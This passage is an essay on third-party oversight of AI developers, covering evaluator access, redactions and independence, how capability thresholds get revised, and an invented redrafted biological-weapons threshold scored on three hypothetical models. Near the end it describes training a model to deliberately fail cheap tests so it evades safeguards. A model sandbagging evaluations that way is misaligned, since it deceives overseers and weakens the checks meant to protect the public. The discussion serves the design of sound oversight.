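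The right to disclose the limits lets readers tell a reassuring report from one with the worrying parts missing. In its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR says it described every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it.

The limit on what Transluce can publish about internal models would matter most for the automated research threshold. If a model were speeding up OpenAI's research, Transluce could publish nothing about it until OpenAI released it. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

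No assessor in the OpenAI pilots has the job of contesting a capability verdict. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). An outsider who thought OpenAI had wrongly placed a model below the High level in biology would still have no procedure for challenging that decision.

The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. She says such conversations "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people it hasn't approved in advance,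 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that even employee-like access achieves little, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges adds that an accountant with such social ties would have to decline the audit.

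Some evidence counts against the charge of dependence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times. After criticising the February risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. An outside challenge can therefore improve a company's argument even when both sides agree on the conclusion.

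The point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but an AI company can end its evaluators' access, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. A law could remove that power, and a contract could limit it by fixing the length of the access and requiring the company to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early.

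Better access for a few evaluators may not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can build safety standards on judgments that others can't examine. On this view, talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a good reason to publish the parts of a verdict that pose little danger. In biology, a developer could release success rates, intervals and the rule used to reach a verdict from them, while keeping the tasks and the model's answers secret.

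### Correcting a threshold or moving it out of the way

Bad wording usually becomes apparent only when a model is close to the threshold, so changing the threshold at that point is weak evidence of bad faith. A better test is whether the reason for the change would be equally good if no model were near the threshold. A finding that scarce expertise is not the main barrier would pass this test, but a wish to avoid costly safeguards for a new model would not.

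A company can always find a respectable reason for changing a threshold after the fact, so it would help if developers published, along with each threshold, the findings that would lead them to raise or lower it. If one of those findings later appears, critics can see that the company didn't invent the reason to suit a particular model. The list will never be complete, and an unlisted reason may be a good one, but the company should have to produce more evidence for it.

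Developers could also apply the new wording to every model they have already judged and publish the results. If a revision changes the verdict only on the newest model, it may have been written to exempt that model, since a rule with enough adjustable conditions can exempt any chosen case. A revision looks more like a correction if it also changes older verdicts, including some in the stricter direction. This check is weak when there are only three or four earlier models to test.

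The company's incentive weakens further if the old threshold stays in force until an independent reviewer approves the new one, and if the model that prompted the change remains subject to the old wording. Changes that make a threshold stricter could take effect at once. Developers may object that this biases every revision towards strictness, but the bias affects only when a change takes effect. A model that didn't need its safeguards would keep them for weeks or months longer.

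Finally, a policy can tie its vague words to reference models, somewhat as taxonomists tie a name to a type specimen. It might state that one named model, with a particular harness, does not significantly help novices, and that another does. Supervaluationists require every way of making a vague term precise to classify the clear cases correctly, so each reference model rules out some possible cut-offs. Two models on opposite sides of the threshold enclose the disputed region, whereas one alone wouldn't show how far "significant help" extends.

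Reference models go out of date as novices get better at using AI and governments improve their defences. Developers can correct for the change in novices by testing the reference model and the new model in the same trial, but this doesn't correct for better defences, which a practice project doesn't include. A model with downloadable weights would be the best lower reference, since outsiders could run it themselves.

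### A redrafted threshold

The following draft is an illustration. All its figures are invented, and no developer uses it. The original wording says that stronger safeguards are necessary once a model "can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon". The redraft replaces this with six clauses:

1. Assessors score the model on four indicators, using harmless tasks: the plans it writes, the faults it diagnoses, the beginners' mistakes it corrects, and the extra novices who finish a practice project with its help. Each indicator has a lower and an upper cut-off, and a result counts as below or above only if its whole 95 per cent interval does.
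2. The model is clearly above the threshold if at least three indicators are above and none is below. It is clearly below if at least three are below and none is above. Otherwise it is borderline.
3. Borderline models get the stronger safeguards until a panel decides otherwise.
4. The panel has three members. The developer names one, a government institute names another, and those two choose the third. The panel may order any test, including a practice trial for a model that seems clearly below.
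5. Anyone may appeal with evidence that could change the result on an indicator. The panel answers in writing within 30 days, and the safeguards stay on in the meantime.
6. A proposal to change the cut-offs must state its reasons and re-run all earlier cases. Looser cut-offs need the panel's approval and don't apply to models already under assessment.

No single indicator is essential, so this is a cluster definition. It is tighter than the one for major depression, because any two models clearly above the threshold must share at least two indicators out of four. Three invented models give these results:

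| Indicator | Below | Above | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable steps in its plans | Under 50% | Over 80% | 30–38%, below | 84–90%, above | 62–72%, borderline |
| Faults diagnosed from notes and photographs | Under 40% | Over 70% | 21–29%, below | 58–68%, borderline | 81–88%, above |
| Beginners' mistakes corrected | Under 40% | Over 70% | 25–33%, below | 74–82%, above | 78–86%, above |
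| Extra novices who finish | Under 5 points | Over 20 points | Not tested | 5–19 points, borderline | 27–43 points, above |
| Verdict | | | Clearly below | Borderline | Clearly above |

Model D fails the three quick tests, so its developer can release it without waiting months for a trial. Model F needs the safeguards. Model E, a strong general model that plans and explains well, gets the safeguards by default.

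Model E's developer appeals and pays for a larger trial. In the first trial, which had 200 people in each group, 10 per cent finished without the model and 22 per cent with it. The second has 800 in each group and the rates are the same, which narrows the interval for the 12-point difference to between 8.5 and 15.5 points. This removes most of the doubt about how much the model helps, but the model is still borderline because "significantly" is vague. The panel now has to apply a standard, and it might ask how many people will use the model and whether a cheaper safeguard would be enough.

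The developer could instead propose raising the practice-project cut-offs to 20 and 35 points, arguing that companies selling DNA now screen their orders better. Re-running the old cases shows that Model E would remain borderline, with two indicators above and one below, while Model F would drop from clearly above to borderline. The panel would want good evidence about screening before accepting the change.

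Model F's developer might try to game the definition by training the model to fail at diagnosing faults. That indicator would fall below its cut-off, but the other results would keep the model borderline, so its safeguards would stay on. Training it to fail all three cheap tests would work better, because the model would then count as clearly below the threshold without a trial. This is the draft's weakest point, and it is why the panel can order a trial. The panel would have grounds for suspicion if a model did far worse on these tests than its other benchmark scores predicted.

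The cut-offs also look more precise than they are. We can test whether this matters by moving them all and seeing which verdicts change. A shift of five points in either direction changes none of the three verdicts. A shift of ten points can make Model D or Model F borderline, depending on the direction, but it never moves a model from clearly below to clearly above. If a small shift did that, the middle zone would be too narrow.

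The panel's decisions don't replace the facts, because the panel can't overrule the measurements, and in clear cases the measurements and the cut-offs determine the verdict. In borderline cases, a supervaluationist would say that there is no fact about "significant help" for the panel to get wrong. An epistemicist would say that there is one, but that no other procedure could find it either. People did choose the cut-offs, and that choice includes a judgment about acceptable risk, which is why Koessler and colleagues would give regulators the leading role in making it. The panel can keep this judgment separate from the measurement by publishing both. For Model E, it would report the uplift of 12 points as well as the decision to require safeguards, so that a reader who would have drawn the line elsewhere could still use the figure.
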